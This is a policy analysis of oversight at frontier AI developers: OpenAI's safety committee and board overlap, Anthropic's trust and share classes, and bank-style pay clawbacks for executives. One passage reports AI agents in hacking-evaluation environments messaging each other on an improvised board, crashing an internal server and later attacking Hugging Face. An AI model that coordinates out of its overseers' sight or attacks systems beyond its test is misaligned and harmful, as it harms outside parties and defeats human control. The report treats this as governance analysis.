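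The foundation could probably fix this itself. Under the California memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the foundation's board decides. But most members of that board also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A board with this view seems unlikely to demand a large oversight staff.

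The overlap between the boards also affects whether committee members can safely refuse a launch. The memorandum bars Kolter, as the committee's chair, from the company's board. He was the only foundation director who didn't sit on both boards until Christiano became the second in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. He kept a post at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

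Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's requirement for two directors outside the company's board by late October 2026. California requires at least one "current" foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, a director appointed later wouldn't count. But the word may more naturally mean anyone who is a director at the deadline.

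Christiano does look willing to disagree with management. According to Jordan News, he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But neither he nor Kolter has the kind of job protection that *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends. The paper proposes funding that the company can't revoke, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. The 2025 agreements contain none of these for the committee's members. Most members of the board that fired Altman in 2023 also left soon afterward, a discouraging precedent for directors who confront a chief executive.

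Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts stay on Meta's platforms, so they have an interest in recommending its design. They report more than 200 decisions, and Meta must follow the board's orders to restore or remove content. But Meta loses very little when the board overrules it on a post, compared with what OpenAI would lose from a three-month delay to its best model. The protections still seem sensible, but the Oversight Board's record doesn't show that they would work when a company has that much to lose.

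Money can influence even the directors who serve only the foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 1% would therefore cost the foundation about $2 billion. Committee members must consider only the mission, so they may not weigh this loss as a financial interest, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer foundation does more good. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

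### Training and internal use

A release veto is weakest on the fourth condition, authority over the right decision. A model can cause harm while OpenAI is still training or testing it, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in separate test environments had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 2026. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began a few days later.

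On at least two of those dates, someone at OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but neither decision was about a release, so a committee that reviewed every launch perfectly might never have seen either decision. This account of the dates comes from Not For Private Gain, which could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, which is useful but comes after the damage.

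It is uncertain whether the committee could have stopped the tests if it had known about them. The California memorandum gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right could be read to cover both. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, so a company that wanted to resist could argue that the committee can stop only releases. The unpublished contract might settle the question.

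The company's own rules do apply before release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Yet OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for hacking before it had added any such safeguards to the framework, as Not For Private Gain points out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Meanwhile, it was designing protections for Astra as it went along.

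The document enforceable under California law is a different one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. Its risk assessments cover released models, and internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI therefore faces legal penalties mainly over releases, and its promises about internal use are largely voluntary.

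Blocking a release may also leave much of the danger in place. A company that can't release a model can still use it internally, and may have more computing power to do so because it isn't serving the model to customers. If 60% of a model's risk came from training and internal use, a release veto could remove at most the other 40%.

OpenAI has started to move its checks earlier. Under the procedure it described in November 2026, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. This is a considerable improvement on a single check before launch. But the determinations made in these reviews only "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. To cover the decisions that matter, the committee would need a definite right to stop a large training run, a risky test and the first use by employees,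 as well as a release.

### Leaving the decision with the chief executive

There are reasonable arguments for giving one executive the final decision. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it could release better models more often than ever, and a committee of part-time directors could hold up dozens of harmless updates. Delay can be dangerous if the new model fixes a security flaw or helps people defend against attacks. A chief executive who decides alone also can't blame anyone else, whereas when several bodies have to approve a launch, each may assume that the others have checked the difficult parts.

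A chief executive can be careful and well informed and still take too much risk, because the company bears only part of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a week early is worth $50 million to the company and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion of damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company's share is only $20 million. An executive who considers only the company's costs would therefore launch early, expecting to gain $30 million. The early launch has an expected loss of $150 million once everyone's costs are included. Holding the executive accountable afterwards doesn't solve this unless the company can pay for the whole disaster.

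The committee's veto could be limited to certain launches so that it doesn't slow every release. The chief executive could keep the decision on routine launches, while the committee would have to approve any model that crossed a new risk threshold and any launch in which the chief executive wanted to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. This is milder than the Future of Life Institute's recommendation to end leadership's power to override the group, because leadership could still override it with the committee's agreement. In an emergency, the committee could have the power to stop work immediately for a week or two, after which the stop would lapse unless the committee gave written reasons for extending it. The committee would be responsible for any decision to stop, while launch decisions would remain the chief executive's responsibility.

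A committee could also become too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster it allowed but might never notice the benefits lost when it delayed a model. Written reasons and time limits would help. Excessive caution seems the smaller worry at OpenAI for now, given only two known formal delays and no reported objection to either.

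## Who appoints the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A safety committee is only as secure as its members' seats. At OpenAI, those seats depend on a board that largely overlaps with the company's own. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders control the stockholder vote that decides the other three.

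Anthropic described these arrangements in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names four trustees and notes an empty fifth seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

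The founders helped choose the first trustees. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This gives investors no say in who becomes a trustee, but it also means that trustees who are close to the founders can elect successors who are too.

The trustees have no stake in Anthropic, so they would lose nothing if withholding a model lowered the company's value. This matters because the founders' stakes are so large. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make each holding worth about $21 billion. If withholding a model cut that valuation by 1%, each holding would lose about $210 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so each founder's personal loss would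 be nearer $42 million.

The directors the trust appoints can own stock, though. In 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. He holds 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. His own shares are trivial for a billionaire, and the fund's gains would go to charity, so these stakes give him a weak incentive to favour profit.

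### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated ownership from voting rights. Of its five share classes, two have only one share each, and three carry no right to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
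| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Only where the law requires | Yes |

The general matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as if both were shares of one vote. The founders can't use the Class F share to replace the trust's directors, and the trust has no say in general stockholder votes.

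The founders hold the Class F share through an entity called Founder LLC. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide how to use it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, so the founders would keep control even after giving away nearly all their shares.

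It is less clear how long this control lasts. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the control ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Dina reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026) that the founders can also name confidential, ranked successors. If those successors count towards the minimum of three, this control could continue long after the founders are gone.

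The Class T share does not expire. When the Class F share ends, the trust will still elect most of the board, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Public investors would then control the general votes but could replace only a few directors each year.

The founders also have some influence over nominations. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on the committee. The trust still elects its own directors, but she will help run the process that normally produces candidates.

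### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to appoint more directors. Anthropic presented the stockholders' power as a failsafe for a new and untested design.

The share classes have changed, and the rules for overriding the trust seem to have changed too. In a commentary on the prospectus, the newsletter thezvi claims that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Other accounts fit this claim. Popular AI describes the employees' Class E shares as carrying votes on "specified protections", and Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from various parties. These accounts suggest that the founders can't remove the trust's powers alone and that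 employees vote separately on the question.

The claim is plausible but not established. It is unclear what majority of employees the founders would need, and whether public investors would also have to agree. The answers make a large difference. If, for illustration, an override needed a supermajority of the general votes, the founders would start with roughly 61% (50.1% from the Class F share and about 11% from their own Class A shares). They would then need about 14% of the remaining votes to reach two thirds, 35% to reach 75%, and 61% to reach 85%.

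A separate employee vote could be a stronger or weaker barrier than any of these, depending on who holds the votes. According to thezvi, Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. Long-serving staff who joined for the mission probably have the most votes. They may care more about safety than ordinary stockholders do, but many will have worked closely with the founders for years and trust them more than they trust four outsiders.

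Anthropic's big commercial partners, Amazon and Google, hold mainly non-voting Class N shares, so they can't abolish the trust on their own. This settles an older worry that a few large investors might assemble the supermajority needed to do so.

### What the public benefit duty requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the directors the trust appoints must weigh stockholders' returns, the interests of anyone the company's conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose. Willison (2026) traced that purpose through Anthropic's incorporation documents. In 2021 it was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". In later versions, the purpose became humanity's "long term benefit".

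Neither wording specifies what a director should do with a profitable but risky model. Under Delaware law, directors meet the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board would probably comply whether it withheld the model because of the danger or released it because of its medical uses.

Few people can enforce the balance either, because only stockholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A fund with a stake in Anthropic could easily meet that threshold, but a member of the public harmed by a model can't bring such a suit. In practice, the duty permits directors to choose safety at investors' expense much more than it requires them to.

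The permission is still useful. Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who buys after reading this will find it hard to complain when Anthropic delays a model. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could discount the stock because of the company's legal form, which may lower its price before any such delay.

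Anthropic's contracts give its directors a financial reason not to withhold a model. The Los Angeles Times reports roughly $500 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, much of which can't be cancelled. If directors withhold a model, the company loses the revenue from it but still owes those payments. A director could reasonably argue that bankrupting the company would also defeat its purpose, and that purpose is broad enough to allow the argument in almost every case.

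### A dispute over one model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars, but tests suggest it could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Three of the four trustees want to withhold it, while all seven founders want to release it in a month. The times below are rough estimates.

1. **The trustees learn of the problem (days, or never).** The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so nobody necessarily asks them about a launch. In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A new model might not count. The trustees would probably depend on a director or an employee to tell them.
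2. **They agree to act (days).** If the trust decides by majority, three votes out of four are enough. If one of the three changed sides, the trustees would be tied, because the fifth seat is empty.
3. **They ask the directors to block the launch (one or two weeks).** The trustees can advise directors but can't give them orders. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions. The directors would have to put the launch on the agenda themselves. If the other three directors sided with the founders, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote to withhold.
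4. **They replace any director who refuses (days to months).** Under Delaware's default rule, the owner of a class's only share can act in writing, without a meeting. If Anthropic's charter keeps that rule, removing a director might take a day. Finding a qualified replacement who is willing to join a public fight with the founders would take much longer. In addition, thezvi describes one seat in the trust's majority as "trickier" than the others. If the trust couldn't quickly refill that seat, it would control three seats out of seven.
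5. **The new board orders management to withhold the model (a day).** The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them here, because this is a board decision. If chief executive Dario Amodei refused, the directors would have to decide whether to dismiss him. The trust can't do it for them, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.
6. **The founders respond (hours to weeks).** They could accept the decision, ask employees to help them overrule the trust, or threaten to resign.

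If the directors were willing, the trustees could get the model's release blocked within the month. If they had to replace even one director, the model would probably be on sale before they finished. The new board could then withdraw it from customers, but couldn't undo attacks that had already happened.

The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular launch. It is much better suited to appointing, long before any dispute, directors who would be willing to stop one. A director who has promised to resist commercial pressure is more useful than a trustee who discovers a problem three weeks before release, so the trust's most important decisions are likely to be routine appointments that attract little attention.

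The trustees could prepare for such a dispute by keeping a list of vetted replacements and asking the board to adopt a standing rule requiring its approval for certain launches. This rule would resemble the approval right of OpenAI's safety committee and would solve the agenda problem in the third step. The founders' likely response is harder to prepare for, and the best evidence about it comes from OpenAI.

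### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors clearly had the legal power to do so, because the nonprofit controlled the company and Microsoft had no vote on the board despite having committed about $13 billion.

On 20 November Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Investors also pressed for his return. Employees had money at risk, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within days of his removal, and most of the directors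 who had removed him left.

The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make employees work for his replacement. If the staff left for Microsoft, the company would not be worth controlling, so the directors had to reverse the firing or lose the organisation, even though no court had overturned their decision.

An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, completed in March 2024, found that the firing followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It did not find that concerns about product safety or the pace of development caused the firing. The reviewers concluded that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how staff react when directors block a dangerous model, but much better evidence that a board can fail to remove a popular chief executive even when it has the legal authority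 to do so.

The founders could exert even more pressure at Anthropic. They run much of its technical work, with Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer, Sam McCandlish as chief architect and Christopher Olah as head of interpretability research. If all seven founders resigned, the directors would have to replace most of the senior leadership at once. Employees also own stock in the company, which is listed, so they could see every day how much a dispute was lowering the share price.

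In some ways, Anthropic's trustees would have an easier time than OpenAI's directors did. They could give employees a specific reason for their decision, such as a test result, whereas OpenAI's board gave a vague one. Some staff might side with them, especially those who joined because of safety. Anthropic would also need money less urgently. According to thezvi, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could survive a long delay without a new funding round.

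The main uncertainty is whether employees would accept the test result. If the founders, several of whom are respected researchers, said the model was safe, four trustees from other fields would struggle to persuade employees otherwise.

### Insulation and expertise

Most of Anthropic's insulation from pressure to put quarterly profits ahead of safety would exist without the trust. Those who favour the trust credit it with this insulation because public investors can't replace most of the board, and the trustees, who can, have no shares to protect. But the Class F share already prevents investors from outvoting the founders, and founder control through special shares is common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

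The trust adds a check on the founders for as long as the Class F share exists. It has little to do if they remain as careful as they say they are, but it is needed if competition or wealth changes their priorities, which is also when they would be most likely to resist it. The Los Angeles Times calls the founders' control "designed to be impregnable" and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders had lost their commitment to safety.

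A more critical view comes from thezvi, who thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI research, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise it wants. The trust had more of that expertise when Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of its first five trustees. The trust is also not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed the founders. The trustees may simply agree with the founders, but outsiders can't rule out that they rarely look closely enough to disagree.

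The same gap exists on the board. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has long, relevant experience in an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them, but he would still need someone else to tell him whether a test of an AI model was any good.

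Research on banks offers some evidence on whether expert directors make a company safer. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, compared US banks by the financial expertise of their independent directors. Before the 2007–2008 crisis, banks with more expert directors took more risk, on both balance-sheet and stock-market measures, and performed slightly better. During the crisis they performed considerably worse. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts. A more likely explanation is that the experts understood the risks and judged them good for shareholders, who would keep all the gains but share the losses with creditors and taxpayers.

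This complicates the case for improving Anthropic's board by adding AI researchers. An expert can spot a misleading safety test but can also be overconfident about managing a risk that would make an outsider hesitate. Directors' goals matter as much as their expertise. The trust has an advantage over bank shareholders here because it can select experts for their caution, whereas the shareholders had reason to select them for their ability to make money.

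Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the people who manage risk below the board. They scored risk management at about 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and well paid relative to the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee met often and included someone with banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better share performance during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

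These are correlations, so they can't show that a strong risk officer would make a reckless bank safer. Cautious banks may appoint strong risk officers and also avoid bad loans for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences in culture. But this doesn't account for changes that happen together, such as when a new chief executive strengthens the risk office and cuts risky lending in the same year. There is also no data on catastrophic AI failures comparable to the decades of data on bank loan losses.

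Even so, the two studies together suggest filling the trust's empty seat with a cautious AI safety researcher and giving the board's safety committee a senior risk officer who has staff and reports directly to the committee. The risk officer could tell the committee about a dangerous model months before launch, when the trust's directors would still have time to stop the launch without anyone having to replace them.

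## Pay that can be taken back: bank bonus rules after 2008

A risk officer who warns directors about a dangerous model will usually be arguing with executives whose wealth depends on launching it. A company can reduce that conflict by making part of the executives' pay depend on what happens after the launch. No frontier developer is publicly known to do this for safety, so the main example is banking, where regulators have required it for more than a decade and researchers have studied the results.

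Banks before 2008 had a timing problem much like the one at AI developers. A banker could collect a bonus in the year he made a loan and keep the money even if the borrower defaulted three years later. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they behave. Their consultation paper on pay, *CP16/24* (2024), lists bonuses that encouraged excessive risk-taking among the causes of the financial crisis.

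### What the UK rules require

Britain's Remuneration Code began in January 2010 and covered many more firms from 2011, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. It is strictest for "material risk takers", employees whose work can significantly affect a bank's risk. They include anyone who can approve or veto loans and trades above certain sizes, and the PRA also expects banks to consider their highest-paid 0.3% of staff. An AI developer's list would probably include anyone who can approve a large training run, give staff access to a new model or release it.

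A bank must pay at least half of a risk taker's bonus in shares or similar instruments and defer part of the bonus for years. It can reduce the deferred part before paying it (malus), and it can demand money back (clawback) for at least seven years after the award, or up to ten for a senior manager under investigation. Clawback applies to bonuses awarded since January 2015. The PRA had planned to allow clawback after a material downturn in a bank's financial performance but dropped that ground from the final rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014).

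The PRA expects banks to consider cutting the pay of the person who made the mistake, of people who knew of the failure and didn't report it, and of senior staff who were indirectly responsible. A bank can cut a bonus from a different year than the one in which things went wrong, and should freeze payouts to anyone under investigation. A serious failure of risk management is grounds for a cut even if the bank lost no money. This would matter a lot at an AI developer, where a near miss may cost the company nothing.

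In October 2025 the regulators loosened the rules, as the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out:

| | Before | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral for higher-paid senior managers | 7 years, with no payments in the first 3 | 4 years, with gradual payments from the start |
| Deferral for other risk takers | 4 or 5 years | 4 years |
| Share of a large bonus deferred | 60% of the whole bonus above a £500,000 threshold | 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest |
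| Further holding period for deferred shares | 6 to 12 months | None |

A senior manager with a £1 million bonus used to have £600,000 of it deferred. Now £468,000 is deferred, for a little over half as long. Banks may also apply the shorter periods to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid. A manager who expected part of her 2022 bonus to stay at risk until 2029 could therefore receive all of it in 2026.

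The regulators had proposed five years for senior managers but reduced it to four after hearing from the industry. Their reasons included competitiveness and the shorter periods in most other countries. The PRA also cited its own analysis, which found that about 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decisions behind them, but fewer than half within three. So roughly 30% emerge after the last deferred payment, and the true share may be higher because the analysis can't include undiscovered harms. Clawback still covers those later years, but recovering money from someone who has spent it, paid tax on it or changed employer is much harder than withholding it.

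One part of the reform made the rules stricter by requiring banks to consider cutting pay further up the management chain. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulators had found that no senior manager lost anything in 80% of the cases in which banks used malus against some employees. For AI developers this is probably the most worrying number from the regime, because even with a legal duty and a regulator watching, banks mostly took money from people below those who set strategy.

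### Did the rules make banks safer?

The best evidence on the code as a whole is moderately encouraging. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) compared UK banks with UK non-banks before and after 2010. They measured how much each institution added to the risk of a wider financial breakdown and how sensitive it was to one. Both measures rose in both groups, but less at the banks. An earlier version of the study found that UK banks also deferred more of their bonuses, as the regulators intended.

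Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, such as a recession. It doesn't remove the effect of changes that hit only banks. Regulators were raising banks' capital requirements in the same years, and some of the improvement may have come from that. Kleymenova and Tuna also found that more chief executives left without being forced out at UK banks than at other UK companies, which may be a real drawback if careful executives were among those leaving.

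The European Union's cap on bonuses was a cruder rule and worked less well. From 2014, it limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. Two Bank of England analysts studied pay at six large UK banks and found that the cap didn't lower total pay, because banks raised salaries as they cut bonuses. *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that only about 4% of the risk takers who received bonuses were near the limit in a given year. For those few, the cap moved money into fixed pay, which a bank can't cancel later. Britain gave this shift as a reason for opposing the cap, which it abolished in 2023.

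The two analysts also found some evidence that deferral raised total pay, as Fortune (2022) reported. This makes sense because people value a delayed and uncertain payment less. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year values £100 in four years at about £68 today, so a bank would have to promise about £146 to match £100 now. The extra cost has some benefit, since it increases the amount the bank can cancel.

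None of these studies shows whether individual bankers took fewer risks. Bank Underground wrote in 2023 that no field study had clearly identified the bonus cap's effect on individuals, because the data were too limited. The closest substitute is a laboratory experiment, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018), in which participants made investment decisions for an imaginary bank under different bonus schemes. They took more risk when their bonus rose in proportion to gains and didn't fall with losses, and a cap or malus made them more cautious.

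That effect weakened or disappeared when participants had to hit a high performance target to earn any bonus, as Harris and colleagues explain in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a bonus requires a 10% return. A safe investment returns 5% for certain, while a risky one has an even chance of gaining or losing 20%. The safe investment is better for the bank on average, but only the risky one can earn the bonus. Capping the bonus makes it smaller, but the banker still has to choose the risky investment to have a chance of getting it.

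Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a follow-up experiment with 253 participants and found a similar problem with competition. When the bonus depended on beating other participants, people took more risk, and the cap and malus restrained them much less. They took less risk when bonuses were available only if the whole team avoided a loss. These results are relevant to AI developers, whose executives hope for enormous gains and compare themselves constantly with a few rivals. But the participants were university students, according to a report by Jones, and they made choices with quick results and small stakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which pay schemes are likely to fail than of how large the effects would be in a real company.

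In the original experiment, Harris and colleagues also found some evidence that people under a cap searched less for good projects, and they pointed out that a banker who screens projects carelessly could make the bank riskier. Similarly, if an AI developer made its product leaders indifferent to results, they might launch less eagerly but also check less carefully.

### Microsoft's security bonus

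The closest parallel to this lever in the technology industry is at Microsoft. In April 2024 a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read American officials' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security plans and milestones. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus would be based on cybersecurity, starting in the new financial year.

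Security decides a third of only one component of the bonus, individual performance. If that component made up, say, 30% of the bonus, security would decide 10% of the total. The annual bonus is also a small part of what Microsoft's leaders earn, because most of their pay is stock.

The first visible change in an award came before the new formula applied, when chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, according to the company's proxy statement, the annual document in which listed US companies disclose executive pay. The reduction was only about 6.5% of the total pay he would otherwise have received. Because of stock awards, his total pay still rose from $48.5 million the previous year to $79.1 million, and it reached $96.5 million the year after.

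Microsoft connected pay with security, and making the cut public probably helped show employees that security mattered. But the cut affected one year's bonus, and the recipient had asked for it, so it is little evidence of whether a board would take money from an executive who objected. Microsoft also rewards progress on plans, which is easier to measure than safety but useful only if the plans are good.

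### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains the most detailed account of executive pay at a company whose main business is frontier AI. For 2025, Dario Amodei received $17.96 million and Daniela Amodei received $16.41 million. According to NDTV Profit, Dario Amodei's pay consisted of $654,167 in salary, about $9.26 million in stock awards, about $4.03 million in options and $4.01 million in other compensation, including personal security. Most of the executives' target pay is equity that vests over time, meaning they gain full ownership in instalments if they stay. Anthropic says this is meant to retain them and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

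The stock awards carried a performance condition that was unrelated to safety. It required the company's registration for its share sale to take effect, and it was met once Anthropic listed. After that, an executive mainly has to keep working there to collect the shares.

Vesting is a little like a bank's deferral, since the executive waits for the money in both cases. But ordinary vesting still pays someone who stayed in the job and ignored a serious risk, while the UK rules let a bank cancel that person's bonus. Some of Anthropic's contracts also speed up vesting when an executive leaves in specified circumstances, which reduces the amount a board could later cancel. Financial Express reports that chief financial officer Krishna Rao could receive early vesting worth about $134 million in certain cases involving a change of control.

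Anthropic's equity gives its executives an indirect financial stake in safety, because they would lose a great deal of money if a disaster sank the share price. But the shares also gain value when a launch succeeds, and harm lowers their price only if investors notice and care about it. A model that mostly harmed outsiders might barely affect the price.

Other companies' filings don't fill the gap. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* compares several of them. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported $10.9 million in compensation for Sundar Pichai in 2025, including $8.8 million for his personal security. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, has promised Elon Musk additional shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Those conditions are an extreme version of the high target that made malus ineffective in the laboratory.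 OpenAI is privately held, so it doesn't have to publish a proxy statement.

No frontier developer has publicly disclosed a scheme under which executives lose pay if a model causes harm or if they ignore a safety rule. Private contracts may contain such terms, but a company would have good reason to publicize them. US stock exchanges do require a clawback, but it recovers only pay that executives received because of misstated financial results, and it reaches back three financial years. Releasing a dangerous model would not trigger it if the company's accounts were accurate.

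Anthropic would be well placed to go first because one director, Vas Narasimhan, already chairs the committee that oversees executive pay and sits on the board's safety and risk committee.

### How much an executive must stand to lose

Suppose an executive gains $5 million by launching a model early, and there is a 2% chance that the launch causes harm that investigators can trace to the decision before the clawback period ends. If the executive would lose an amount *F* in that case, the expected loss is 0.02 × *F*. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if *F* is more than $5 million ÷ 0.02, or $250 million.

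Taking back only the $5 million would have almost no deterrent effect, because the expected loss would be $100,000, leaving an expected gain of $4.9 million. A clawback deters only if it takes much more than the bonus for the decision in question, so the UK rule allowing banks to cut awards from other years is important.

The required forfeiture depends heavily on the chance of being caught:

| Chance of traceable harm within the clawback period | Forfeiture needed to offset a $5 million gain |
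| --- | --- |
| 90% | $5.6 million |
| 20% | $25 million |
| 2% | $250 million |
| 0.1% | $5 billion |

The example's $250 million is about 14 times Dario Amodei's reported pay for 2025. At the end of that year he held 1,717,000 unvested stock units, worth about $30.3 million according to Financial Express. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, which implies roughly $87.50 a share, they would be worth about $150 million. He received more equity in 2026, so a board that could cancel all of these holdings might get near $250 million.

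A founder may gain much more from launching early, though. If an early launch added 0.1% to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, a founder's 1.4% stake would grow by about $21 million, and the forfeiture would have to exceed $1 billion. The founders own most of those shares outright, so malus doesn't apply to them. They could volunteer to place some in escrow with an independent party for ten years, to be released only if nothing had gone wrong. About 5% of each founder's stake would be enough in this example. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity doesn't change the comparison much, because it reduces their personal gain and loss by the same proportion.

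The calculation also assumes that the board will take the money. If it did so in only one case out of five, the forfeiture in the original example would have to rise from $250 million to $1.25 billion. But most people dislike large losses more than they like equal gains, and executives also fear dismissal and disgrace, so a smaller forfeiture could deter some of them, especially those who already had doubts about the launch.

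The lever fails most clearly for catastrophes. The probability of one in any single launch may be far below 2%, in which case the required forfeiture would exceed what almost anyone owns. The harm may take longer than seven years to appear, or result from a dozen decisions by different people. If it destroys the company, the executive's unvested shares become worthless anyway, so malus takes nothing more from them.

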